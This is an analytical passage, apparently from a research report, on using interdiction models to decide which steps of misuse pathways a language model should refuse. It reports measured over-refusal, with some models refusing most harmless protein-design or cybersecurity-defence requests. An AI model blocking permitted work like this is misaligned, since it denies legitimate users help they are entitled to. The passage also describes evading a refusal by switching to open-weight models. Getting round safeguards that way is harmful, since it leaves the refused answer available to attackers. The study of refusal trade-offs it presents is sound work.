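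Refusing to discuss a subject is more like delaying a group of tasks than closing a road. The tasks in a group need not all be delayed equally, since each group has its own set of possible delays. In one version a block slows every task in the group, while in another it slows only one, as when an expert is called away and only one of the jobs waiting for that expert is delayed.

Wu and colleagues work through a project of eight tasks in three groups, which takes 13 units of time if nobody interferes. Blocking any one group delays the project by 2 units. Blocking the best pair delays it by 5, more than the two separate delays combined, while other pairs do less well. The best pair lengthens a chain of tasks that was not initially critical. Part of the effect of either block alone only brings this chain up to the length of the old critical path, and when both blocks fall on the chain, that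 gap has to be closed only once.

Here too, testing blocks one at a time gives no hint of which two to choose. In a project, blocks reinforce each other when they lie on the same chain, rather than by closing detours as they do in a shortest-path network. A defender should therefore look for blocks that an attacker will meet one after another.

A greedy defender with k blocks always makes the project at least 1/k as long as the best plan would, whereas in shortest-path interdiction a greedy defender has no guarantee. This bound is tolerable with two blocks, where it is half the best possible length, but weak with ten, where it is a tenth. In tests on networks of about 5,000 tasks, more careful search methods matched a commercial solver's solutions in much less time, and sometimes found better ones.

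### How hard it is to choose the tasks

Project interdiction can be easier than shortest-path interdiction, which is NP-hard even when every block requires the same resources. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) shows how the difficulty grows as the attacker gains more freedom.

| What the model includes | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One method, fixed task times, equal block costs | Solvable in polynomial time |
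| One method, fixed task times, unequal block costs | Weakly NP-complete |
| One method, and the attacker can pay to speed up tasks | Strongly NP-complete |
| Alternative methods | NP-hard, and possibly outside NP |

The first case is easy because the attacker has no decisions to make. In a project with only one method, the attacker must complete every chain of tasks, so the defender just has to make one chain very long. Lengthening a shortest path is harder because the defender has to deal with every good route at once. The project's duration is the length of its longest path, so calculating the duration and choosing what to block are both maximisation problems. A computer can go through the network in order and record the longest chain leading to each point for each number of blocks used so far. The last entry is the longest project duration the defender can force.

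When some steps use more of the budget to delay than others, the choice becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag that holds a limited weight. "Weakly" NP-complete means that the same step-by-step method still works in a time proportional to the budget, counted in whole units, which is quick unless that number is enormous.

If the attacker can speed up tasks, the problem becomes strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small. The proof constructs a project in which the attacker can afford to undo the delay to all but one of the final tasks, so the defender succeeds only if the blocks together affect every final task. Finding a small set of blocks that does this is the set-covering problem, which is known to be hard. The attacker's ability to speed up tasks matters for partial refusals, because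 an attacker who saves money on the steps a model still helps with can spend it on speeding up the steps the model refuses.

When the attacker can choose among alternative methods, even calculating the delay caused by a given set of blocks is hard, because the defender has to find the attacker's best combination of methods. Brown and colleagues prove that this is itself NP-complete, which is why they suspect that the full problem lies outside NP. *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions* (2025) proves that for many other NP-complete problems, including knapsack and the travelling salesman problem, finding the fewest elements to block so that no solution remains is among the hardest problems in a class thought to be larger than NP. Project scheduling is not one of the problems it covers.

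In practice an attacker may have only two or three methods, and Brown and colleagues suggest solving the problem separately for each one and keeping the best plan. This works if the defender will learn which method the attacker is using before placing the blocks. Otherwise it can fail badly. Suppose two methods take 10 weeks each, and the defender has one block, which adds 5 weeks to whichever method it is placed on. The separate calculations both give 15 weeks, but an attacker who sees the block will use the other method and finish in 10. A developer that publishes one set of refusals for everyone can't wait to learn each attacker's method, so it has to solve the harder problem of choosing one set of blocks against all the methods together.

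Grouping tasks makes the problem hard even when task times are fixed and costs are equal. Wu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can then guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the longest achievable project duration. A developer faces this version of the problem if refusals act on subjects rather than on single steps.

*Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) replaces the fixed project network with a list of possible actions. The attacker begins with some capabilities, and each action requires certain facts to be true and makes other facts true. An action can have several requirements that must all be met, and several actions can produce the same result, in which case any one of them is enough. The defender pays to remove actions or starting capabilities, and the attacker then looks for the best remaining plan. The two sides can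 also value outcomes differently, whereas in the 2009 study every week the attacker loses is a week the defender gains. That suits a developer, who may care far more about preventing an outcome than the attacker cares about achieving it.

This generality makes the defender's problem PSPACE-complete, even if each measure removes only one action. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP. *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs* studies the variant in which the defender changes only the attacker's starting position. This variant is formally similar to withholding knowledge, but it assumes that the defender can take away knowledge the attacker already has, while a developer can usually only decline to add to it.

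### Committing in advance or adapting

In the 2009 study, the defender places every block before the project begins. Brown and colleagues call this conservative because a defender who holds some blocks back and reconsiders later can do no worse. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) compares static and adaptive strategies when task durations are not known in advance. A static defender commits to a plan at the start, while an adaptive one watches which tasks finish and decides as the project goes along.

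They make both versions tractable by assuming that task times are memoryless, meaning that how long a task has already taken doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to need. The static problem then becomes a mixed-integer program. The adaptive problem becomes a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, which a computer can solve by computing the value of each possible state of the project. The assumption is strong, because a task that is nine-tenths done normally has less time left than one that has just begun.

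Gutin's thesis, an earlier version of this work, measured the gain from adapting. In an example with five tasks and three blocks, the best adaptive plan raised the average completion time to about 184 units, while a fixed plan raised it to about 150. The fixed plan did better with only two blocks, raising the average to about 159. Gutin had computed it as if every task would take its average time, so it protected the defender's interests on one chain of tasks and ignored others that might take longer.

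Such large gains were unusual. Over many random networks, an adaptive plan beat the fixed plan by up to about 8% on average, and beat a simpler policy of recalculating the fixed plan at every stage by only 1 to 3%. The advantage grew when the attacker could respond by speeding up tasks. In ten-task projects of this kind, the adaptive plan's average lead over a fixed plan reached 40% in the most favourable setting.

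Refusals that a developer trains into a model are close to the static version, because they stay the same for every user until the developer changes the model. A developer that considers what a user has already asked is closer to the adaptive version, but would have much less information than the defender in these papers, who sees each task finish. The developer sees only questions, and a person may stop asking about a step because they have finished it, found it too difficult, or got an answer from someone else.

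## Mapping a misuse pathway and finding its bottlenecks

Every interdiction model described so far starts from a finished map that gives the length of each arc. For a misuse pathway, a developer would first have to decide what the points, arcs and lengths represent, and then find a value for each length.

### Points, arcs and lengths

Each point in the network has to record everything that affects what a person can do next. Suppose someone learning to repair old clocks needs ten pieces of knowledge and can acquire them in any order. Each combination of pieces is a different state, so the network has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 points, and with twenty pieces it has more than a million. A project network stays small because it has one entry per task, but whoever builds it has to know which tasks are required and which are alternatives.

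Each arc needs a test of completion, such as whether a repaired clock has run for a day, because nobody can time a step as vague as "understands clocks". Short, specific arcs would allow narrower refusals, but each one needs its own estimates.

Each arc also needs two lengths, one with the model's help and one with the next best source, and both depend on the person. Asking a model might save an experienced clockmaker ten minutes and a beginner a month.

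Nobody appears to have published work that solves an interdiction model to choose what a language model should refuse, though there is work on choosing refusals by other means. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) criticises policies that ban whole topics or rely on lists of offensive techniques, because these can give inconsistent answers and hinder legitimate defenders. It proposes judging requests by their content, which does not require a map of routes. The closest work on mapping routes is also in cybersecurity, where companies have records of many real attacks.

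### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's four-stage method. The method builds on a standard description of a cyberattack as a chain of seven phases, from studying the target to achieving the attack's aim.

1. Collect typical attacks. The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They picked seven archetypes, including phishing and denial-of-service attacks, favouring those that were common, caused serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They compare this collection to the basket of goods that statisticians price to measure inflation.

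2. Find the bottlenecks. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen well-known attacks, phase by phase, in working days and money. To keep the estimates comparable, they always imagined the same attacker, a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. Any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources counted as a bottleneck.

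3. Test a model on the bottlenecks. The tests should measure how far the model lowers the cost of a phase, for example by saving time or reducing the skill required.

4. Combine the results into a score for the model's effect on the cost of each kind of attack.

The experts' estimates produced 34 bottlenecks across the thirteen attacks, or about 2.6 per attack. On average, the most resource-intensive phase took about 36% of the resources and the least intensive about 3%. The 10% threshold is low, since seven phases that used equal resources would take about 14% each and would all count as bottlenecks. Some of the averages are also sensitive to outliers. One phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 when the team left out one exceptional attack.

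The team then tried an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also found that existing tests neglected some phases in which AI could be especially effective. The score is now out of date, but the way the team used such scores still matters. They charted potential cost reductions for each phase based on how well the model did on the challenges. However, a success rate doesn't measure cost reduction, because a model that solves a third of the challenges might save an attacker a third of the work, nearly all of it or none.

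Two parts of an interdiction model are missing here, a budget and an attacker who responds to the defender. The eight-arc network from earlier shows why they matter. Analysts who studied past attacks on that network would see the four-day route, s-a-b-t, and find that its longest arc is b-t. Removing b-t adds only one day, because attackers switch to s-a-c-t. On the new route, a-c and c-t both take two days, so a bottleneck analysis cannot choose between them. But removing b-t and c-t forces attackers onto the 20-day route, while removing b-t and a-c leaves them an 8-day route. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and they plan to update their collection of attacks as this happens. That is a reasonable way to keep up with attackers, but it does not predict which route they will take after a particular block.

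The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, connects bottlenecks to refusals more directly. In its guidance on cyber risk, it advises developers to state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and resources, trace each scenario step by step, and look for the steps hardest for the attacker. Developers can then concentrate on preventing their models from making those steps easier. They can also match each scenario to tests of what the model can do, and use the results to decide which kinds of query the model should refuse or which outputs to monitor more closely.

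Most developers would probably want to work this way, and the approach is close to an interdiction model's solution when every bottleneck lies on every route. But the approach has no rule for choosing among bottlenecks when refusing help with all of them would reduce the language model's usefulness too much.

### Risk models that multiply the steps

Other researchers have tried to put numbers on whole pathways. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides one cyberattack scenario into six steps and asks experts what a model's test scores imply for the attacker's chances at each. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models. They estimate expected yearly damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that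 an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. The chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the chance of completing step i after completing the steps before it.

If each step has length −ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is its chance of success, the lengths along a route add up to −ln P, where P is the chance that the whole route succeeds. The shortest route is therefore the one most likely to succeed. A refusal that halves a step's chance of success adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the route's length, whether the chance falls from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%.

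So in this kind of model, a step's importance depends on the ratio by which the language model raises the attacker's chance of success, and difficulty has no special importance. The DeepMind method instead looks first for steps that consume a lot of resources. The more appropriate approach depends on what happens after a failure. If an attacker can simply try again, a difficult step mainly takes time and money, so it makes sense to add these up across the steps. Multiplying probabilities makes more sense when one failure ends the attempt.

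Murray and colleagues also allow for different ways of completing a step. They distinguish three cases, shown below for two independent techniques that each have a 50% chance of working.

| What the step requires | Chance of success | Chance if the defender stops one technique |
|---|---|---|
| Both techniques | 25% | 0% |
| Either one, and the attacker can try both | 75% | 50% |
| Either one, but the attacker can try only one | 50% | 50% |

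In the last case the block achieves nothing, because the attacker just picks the other technique.

These models still cannot determine what a language model should refuse. Each scenario follows a single overall path, and the defender does not react. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, so refusals have no effect in them. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. One factor for the whole language model would show how much safeguards matter overall, but choosing among refusals would need a separate factor for each step.

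The estimates were also hard to obtain. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only one of the nine scenarios, which required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a lowest and highest plausible value. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but the human estimates implied increases in total risk that were sometimes more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

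They had considered using an attack tree, a more detailed map that branches into the different series of steps an attacker could take. They decided against it because no single target would represent all the others, data at that level are sparse, and it might be impossible to collect enough expert estimates. An interdiction model needs much the same detail. Cybersecurity is also a relatively favourable case for gathering data, since attacks are frequent and companies investigate them. For a rare kind of catastrophe, there may be no past cases to learn from.

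### Measuring a length with a trial

The most direct way to measure how much a model shortens a step is to randomly assign people to do the same task with or without the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content.

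The trial's main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. Other results suggested a smaller effect. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and finished one of them about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps, more people succeeded with models than without. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

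For an interdiction model, the times and the progress through small steps are more useful than the main outcome. So few people completed the whole sequence that the trial provides little information about the length of the route, but it gives some idea of where the models saved time. The plausible effects still range from a slight hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success. In the eight-arc network, the best pair of blocks changed once each block's delay exceeded 4 days. With estimates this uncertain, a developer often couldn't tell which side of such a threshold they were on.

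The choice of task makes a large difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts without language models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study was only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern, but the effect is probably too large for this to explain it.

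Together, the two studies suggest that the models of 2025 shortened the steps of finding and applying information much more than the hands-on steps. If a pathway consists mostly of practical work, refusals may have little effect on its total length. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices left some of the available help unused, so the measured uplift could grow as people get better at using models, even if the models stay the same.

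Test scores are a poor substitute for such trials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that before the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anyone who converted that score into a length would have expected a much bigger effect than Hong and colleagues found.

Both studies compared people using language models with people who had none, so they would overstate the delay a refusal causes when another model can help instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a more suitable comparison. The developer, Reflection, tested whether its new model helped novices plan a harmful biological project more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. The trial was small, covered only planning and contained a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offered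 material help, but a trial of that size could easily miss a real effect.

Measuring every arc on a map this way would be slow. To cover five tasks, Hong and colleagues' trial offered each participant 156 hours of laboratory time, or nearly 24,000 hours for the whole group. Its results from the summer of 2025 came out in February 2026, and today's models are far stronger than the ones in the trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory trials with only 8 and 10 participants. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and recommends running a new trial every six months. A developer could use trials to check a few important arcs, but would have to rely on expert judgement for the rest.

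### Steps missing from the map

Wrong lengths do limited damage if the errors are moderate. Suppose every estimated length, including the delays, is within a fraction ε of the true one. The estimated length of every route is then also within ε, and the plan that looks best on the estimates achieves at least

(1 − ε) / (1 + ε)

of the longest delay-inclusive route that the defender could have forced. With errors of up to 20%, that is two-thirds of the best possible result.

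A missing arc has no such limit. In the eight-arc network, a defender with two blocks removes b-t and c-t and expects the attacker to need 20 days. Suppose there is also a 3-day arc from a to t that the defender doesn't know about. The attacker uses s-a-t and arrives in 4 days, the same as if the defender had done nothing. With the full map, the defender would have removed s-a and forced a route of 8 days. If the direct route took 1,000 days, the defender would expect to delay the attacker by years, but the attacker would still arrive in 4 days.

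*Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* introduced a model in which the defender learns the map over repeated rounds. In each round, the defender blocks up to k of the arcs it knows, the attacker takes the shortest remaining route, and the defender adds any new arcs on that route to its map. According to Ketkov and Prokopyev's summary of the main result, a defender who always chooses the best blocks on the known part of the map, and assumes that any arc of uncertain length has its maximum possible length, will reach a plan as good as one made with the full map after a finite number of rounds. The defender can also tell when it has reached such a plan.

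The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who plans ahead. Ketkov and Prokopyev tested attackers who chose each route partly for what it would reveal to the defender. In ten-round games on one class of random networks, planning ahead almost never helped when the defender had one block. When the defender had ten, these attackers did better in about 62% of cases, and worse in about 24%, than attackers who always took the shortest route.

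Later work relaxes other assumptions. In *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback*, the defender knows every arc but only upper and lower limits on each arc's length, and after each round learns only the total length of the attacker's route. In *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning*, the defender must also learn what resources the attacker has and which activities are possible. That is closer to a developer's position, because people may find uses for a model that its developer never considered.

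All of these defenders learn by letting attackers through. This can be acceptable for smuggling, since a patrol that misses one shipment can do better next month, but even one completed route may be too many if it leads to a catastrophe. Developers would also see much less than these models assume, because part of an attacker's route may lie outside their service. And an attacker who has learned something does not have to learn it again in the next round.

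The learning models also give the attacker the full map, which a novice who needs a language model's help would not have. According to *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026), *Shortest path network interdiction with asymmetric information* (2008) examines a game in which the defender knows everything and the attacker has limited knowledge of the path lengths. Misjudging these lengths can make the attacker's route longer but never shorter, so for the same map and blocks, the standard model gives the least delay the defender can expect.

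A language model can remove this advantage by telling the attacker which approach is easiest. Murray and colleagues list help with strategy and planning among the things their risk models do not capture well. Such advice is also awkward to represent in an interdiction model, because it helps the attacker find the short arcs without shortening any of them. A developer who refused help only with individual steps could therefore leave this advice available.

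### The danger of an accurate map

A map good enough to choose refusals would also be useful to an attacker. Anyone who had the arcs and their lengths could compute the shortest route with a standard algorithm, and a novice would gain the most because they start with the least knowledge. The defender's solution would also be sensitive, since it would show which route remained easiest after the refusals.

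How serious this is depends on the subject. Cybersecurity already has detailed public catalogues of attackers' methods, so a risk model built from them adds less to what attackers can already learn. Murray and colleagues published one of their baseline models in full and argue that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. For a rarer and more destructive kind of misuse, putting scattered facts in order and marking the difficult steps could help an attacker substantially, even if every fact were public.

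However, secrecy makes the map less reliable. A missing arc is the error that can make a plan worthless, and outside specialists with experience the mapmakers lack are the most likely to notice it. A developer could show the map to a few trusted reviewers, but they would miss more than a whole field would, and other researchers would have to accept the result without checking it.

Users can see which questions are refused, so refusals may reveal part of a map that a developer keeps secret. If a developer refused only the few questions that an interdiction model picked out, users could infer which steps the developer considered most important. Refusing some less important questions as well would make those steps harder to identify, but it would withhold even more information from legitimate users.

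## What a refusal costs legitimate users, and how precisely it can be aimed

In an interdiction model, every block uses a known part of the defender's budget. When the block is a refusal, its price is the value lost by every legitimate user who needed the answer:

r = Σ (vᵤ − aᵤ)

The sum is over the legitimate users who would have asked, vᵤ is what the model's answer is worth to user u, and aᵤ is what the next best source is worth to them. The total loss is 5,000 hours if 10,000 people each lose half an hour, and 800 hours if 20 specialists each lose a 40-hour week.

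When a model refuses, legitimate users and attackers can both turn to the next best source, so better alternatives reduce both the harm to legitimate users and the delay to attackers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about a laboratory method for preparing patient samples. It refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, for between four cents and a dollar, and Quick, who knows the method well, marked their answers at 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 5, an older model that did answer, got 75%. The refusal barely inconvenienced the researchers, but an attacker could have switched models just as easily. The test covered only one question, marked by one expert.

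Some honest users can't switch to another tool when a model refuses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can use tools without safeguards, while the people defending a company's computers have to follow its rules. A refusal may then delay the defender more than the attacker. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that in automated protein design, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain of tasks. A single refusal can therefore stop an honest project as well as a harmful one.

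The losses to legitimate users from separate refusals do not simply add up, although the budget constraint in Israeli and Wood's model adds them. Suppose 1,000 people need answers A and B together for the same legitimate job. Refusing A stops all of them, so refusing B as well causes no further loss. If either answer would do, refusing one causes almost no loss, but refusing both stops everyone. Adding the losses from each refusal would overstate the total in the first case and understate it in the second.

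### Do harmful and honest routes share their steps?

Closing the bridge was the best way to stop the smuggler, but most people who crossed it were going to work. Similarly, the steps that several harmful routes share may also be useful in most legitimate projects.

Some evidence supports this. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) compared a language model's internal representations of exam questions on hazardous biology and on ordinary virology. About 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. That overlap is large, but the measure is rough because the analysis reduced more than 5,000 dimensions to two. Two questions can also have similar representations without being steps on the same route.

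Whole projects can also overlap. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN article (McPhillips, 2026), reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity and could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm. However, Anthropic had singled out these projects because they looked worrying, and the users in the five cases had disguised the purpose of their work. The cases show that honest and harmful routes can be hard to tell apart, but not that most honest work resembles these cases.

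Other evidence suggests that many steps are not shared. In a study by Linder and colleagues, cybersecurity experts rated some requests as daily work for defenders and others as having almost no legitimate use. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a proposal from the AI security company Irregular, argues that basic techniques are useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere, whereas expert knowledge is harder to find and relevant to fewer people. If so, refusing an advanced step affects fewer legitimate users than refusing a basic one and delays attackers more. A developer could then leave most shared steps open without giving up much protection.

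Refusals are hardest to decide on for steps that many legitimate users need and that a model makes much easier. Sustained help with a failing experiment may be one such step. The claim that the refusals that prevent the most harm also burden legitimate users the most is plausible for some steps. It is unproven as a general rule, because nobody seems to have counted how many legitimate and harmful routes pass through the same steps.

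### Weighing refusals in cybersecurity

*Navigating Dual-Use* assumes that any policy will refuse some honest requests and answer some harmful ones, so a developer should explicitly weigh the two errors against each other. It suggests considering how harmful a request tends to be, how much expertise the answer contains, the user's history, and timing. For example, a request to exploit a newly published software flaw deserves more caution than a request to exploit one patched on most systems years ago.

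Linder and colleagues, most of them at Irregular, published a more detailed framework in 2026. It rates the technical content of each request on five criteria and leaves out the user's stated intent, which anyone can invent.

| Criterion | What it measures | Lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack's work the answer would do | Almost none to nearly all |
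| Offensive Risk | The likely harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise that the answer contains | Non-expert to 10 or more years' experience |
| Defensive Benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such requests | Almost never to routinely |

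Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer raises the chance of a successful attack, and risk indicates how bad that attack would be. Benefit and frequency approximate how much legitimate users lose when the model refuses. Complexity also affects this loss, because an expert answer lets less experienced defenders do work they otherwise couldn't.

Linder and colleagues illustrate the criteria with two nearly identical requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a specialised network device. Both requests fall in the same category under three established classifications of cyberattacks. The experts rated the Windows request as low in risk, within the reach of someone with one to three years' experience, and quite common among honest users. They rated the other as medium in risk, expert-level and quite uncommon. A developer could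 reasonably answer the first and refuse the second. Both requests had negligible defensive benefit, so the difference in how much a refusal would harm honest users depends on how common each request is and how much expertise it needs. Refusing the Windows request would affect honest users more often, but they would find the expert-level answer harder to replace.

The framework does not specify how much risk a given benefit justifies. Its strictest example policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Applied to every request, this policy would forbid converting pictures between formats, which the experts rated as having negligible defensive benefit, so it only makes sense for requests that already concern security. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the framework, warns that even for those requests it would probably block many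 useful ones. Other example policies combine all five criteria in a decision tree. Linder and colleagues do not recommend any one policy over the others, because the choice depends on how much risk an organisation will accept.

The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. Experts sometimes disagreed about how much experience a task required. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and suggest basing them on data. A developer is well placed to do this because its own records show how often people ask each kind of question, though not which of those people are honest. The burden a refusal puts on legitimate users may therefore be easier to estimate than the delay it causes.

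The framework rates each request by the attack its answer would help most. It does not consider what an attacker would do after a refusal, which limits its use as a guide to blocking routes. It would therefore miss pairs like b-t and c-t in the eight-arc network, where refusing both achieves far more than the sum of the effects of refusing each alone. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* also sets out criteria for refusal, with categories of task that an agent should decline.

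### How often models refuse legitimate work

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The versions differed only in the protein, which was a harmless human protein, a borderline case or a dual-use one. In May 2026 they ran every version five times on each of 19 models. The refusal rate for the harmless versions ranged from 0% to 91.5%, depending on the model.

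| Model | Harmless versions refused | Dual-use versions refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

The difference in the last column measures how well a model separates the two kinds of request. It weights both errors equally, so a developer who feared a catastrophe far more than lost research might prefer Opus 4.5 to Grok. But the dual-use versions also described legitimate research, so some refusals of those requests blocked legitimate work too. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, Grok and both Claude models refused every time. Grok's result suggests that a model can refuse plainly harmful requests without refusing much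 ordinary work.

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless versions more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use versions were already at 100%. The extra refusals therefore brought no benefit on this test, although it doesn't measure whether the newer model's safeguards resist determined attackers better. When all the proteins were harmless, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Half of the 18 leading models also gave hedged, partial help with dual-use requests, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

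Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 real requests from a cybersecurity contest in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 either refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The models failed to help with 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They helped with every request to analyse activity logs.

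Requests containing words such as "exploit" were refused 2.7 times as often as other requests, though some of the gap may reflect differences in the tasks themselves. Requests from students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for students who did not say so. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have prompted some of the refusals. Today's models may behave differently, but these results show that refusals aimed at attackers can fall most heavily on defenders.

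A specialised safeguard might be more accurate. *BioFirewall* (2026) proposes a screen for AI agents that plan biological designs, and reports that the screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. A general-purpose model refused two of five such plans, though five is too few for a reliable comparison. The 288 plans also test only for wrongful refusals, so a screen that approved everything would do just as well on them.

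### Teaching a model to avoid one subject

When a model refuses a dangerous subject, it is hard to tell whether the technique being tested or the model's existing safety training caused the refusal. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) avoids this problem by making models refuse harmless subjects such as rivers. Its benchmark, SELECT, takes 394 concepts from a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) and arranges them in a tree from broad to narrow.

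A model told to avoid rivers should refuse questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model refuses questions about the target concept, how often it refuses questions about narrower concepts, and how often it still answers questions about the target's siblings (oceans) and parents (bodies of water).

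The researchers tested six models and five techniques. Two techniques used written instructions, with or without worked examples. Another, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity when a question seems to concern the target. The other two used fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. A few results show the range:

| Model and technique | Target refused | Narrower concepts refused | Related concepts answered |
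|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions with examples | 99.7% | 79.6% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, activation steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic fine-tuning | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instructions with examples | 99.4% | 97.6% | 23.3% |

Most techniques made models refuse more than 80% of questions about the target concept, but on average the refusal rate was 19% lower for narrower concepts within it. That gap is serious if an attacker needs to know about one particular river. With basic fine-tuning, the rate was only 7% lower, but models also refused more related questions than with most other techniques.

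Vasisht and colleagues found that refusals became less precise as their targets became narrower. Refusals of the target rose by about 7% between the first and fifth levels of the tree, but models also refused more questions about its siblings and parents. A likely reason is that narrow concepts resemble their neighbours more closely than broad ones do.

Models had even more difficulty with the benchmark's 156 compound subjects. For example, a model should refuse questions about the damage that nylon production does to rivers but still answer questions about nylon or rivers separately. With basic fine-tuning, models answered only 47.7% of the related questions they should have answered. This matters because the danger in a misuse pathway may also lie in combining ordinary subjects.

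SELECT tested models from 2024 on questions that GPT-4o wrote, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The tree records which concepts are kinds of other concepts, whereas a map of misuse would record what a person must know before taking the next step. SELECT therefore measures how precisely a refusal can cover a subject, but a single step toward misuse may require knowledge from several subjects.

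### Training a model on the answers it must refuse

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed Token Inoculation, a two-stage method for making refusals more precise. Their idea is that a model can better separate hazardous questions from similar harmless ones if it knows the hazardous answers.

1. The researchers continue a model's training on biology documents. They score each sentence for hazard by comparing its meaning with sets of keywords, and place a special marker before those above a threshold, about 40% of the sentences.

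2. They then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions in two forms. With the marker present, the model learns to give the hazardous answer. Without it, the model learns to refuse. Ordinary questions and answers make up the rest of the training data.

The developer never supplies the marker when the model is in use, so the model refuses. Typing the marker into a question didn't unlock the answers, and refusals rose slightly.

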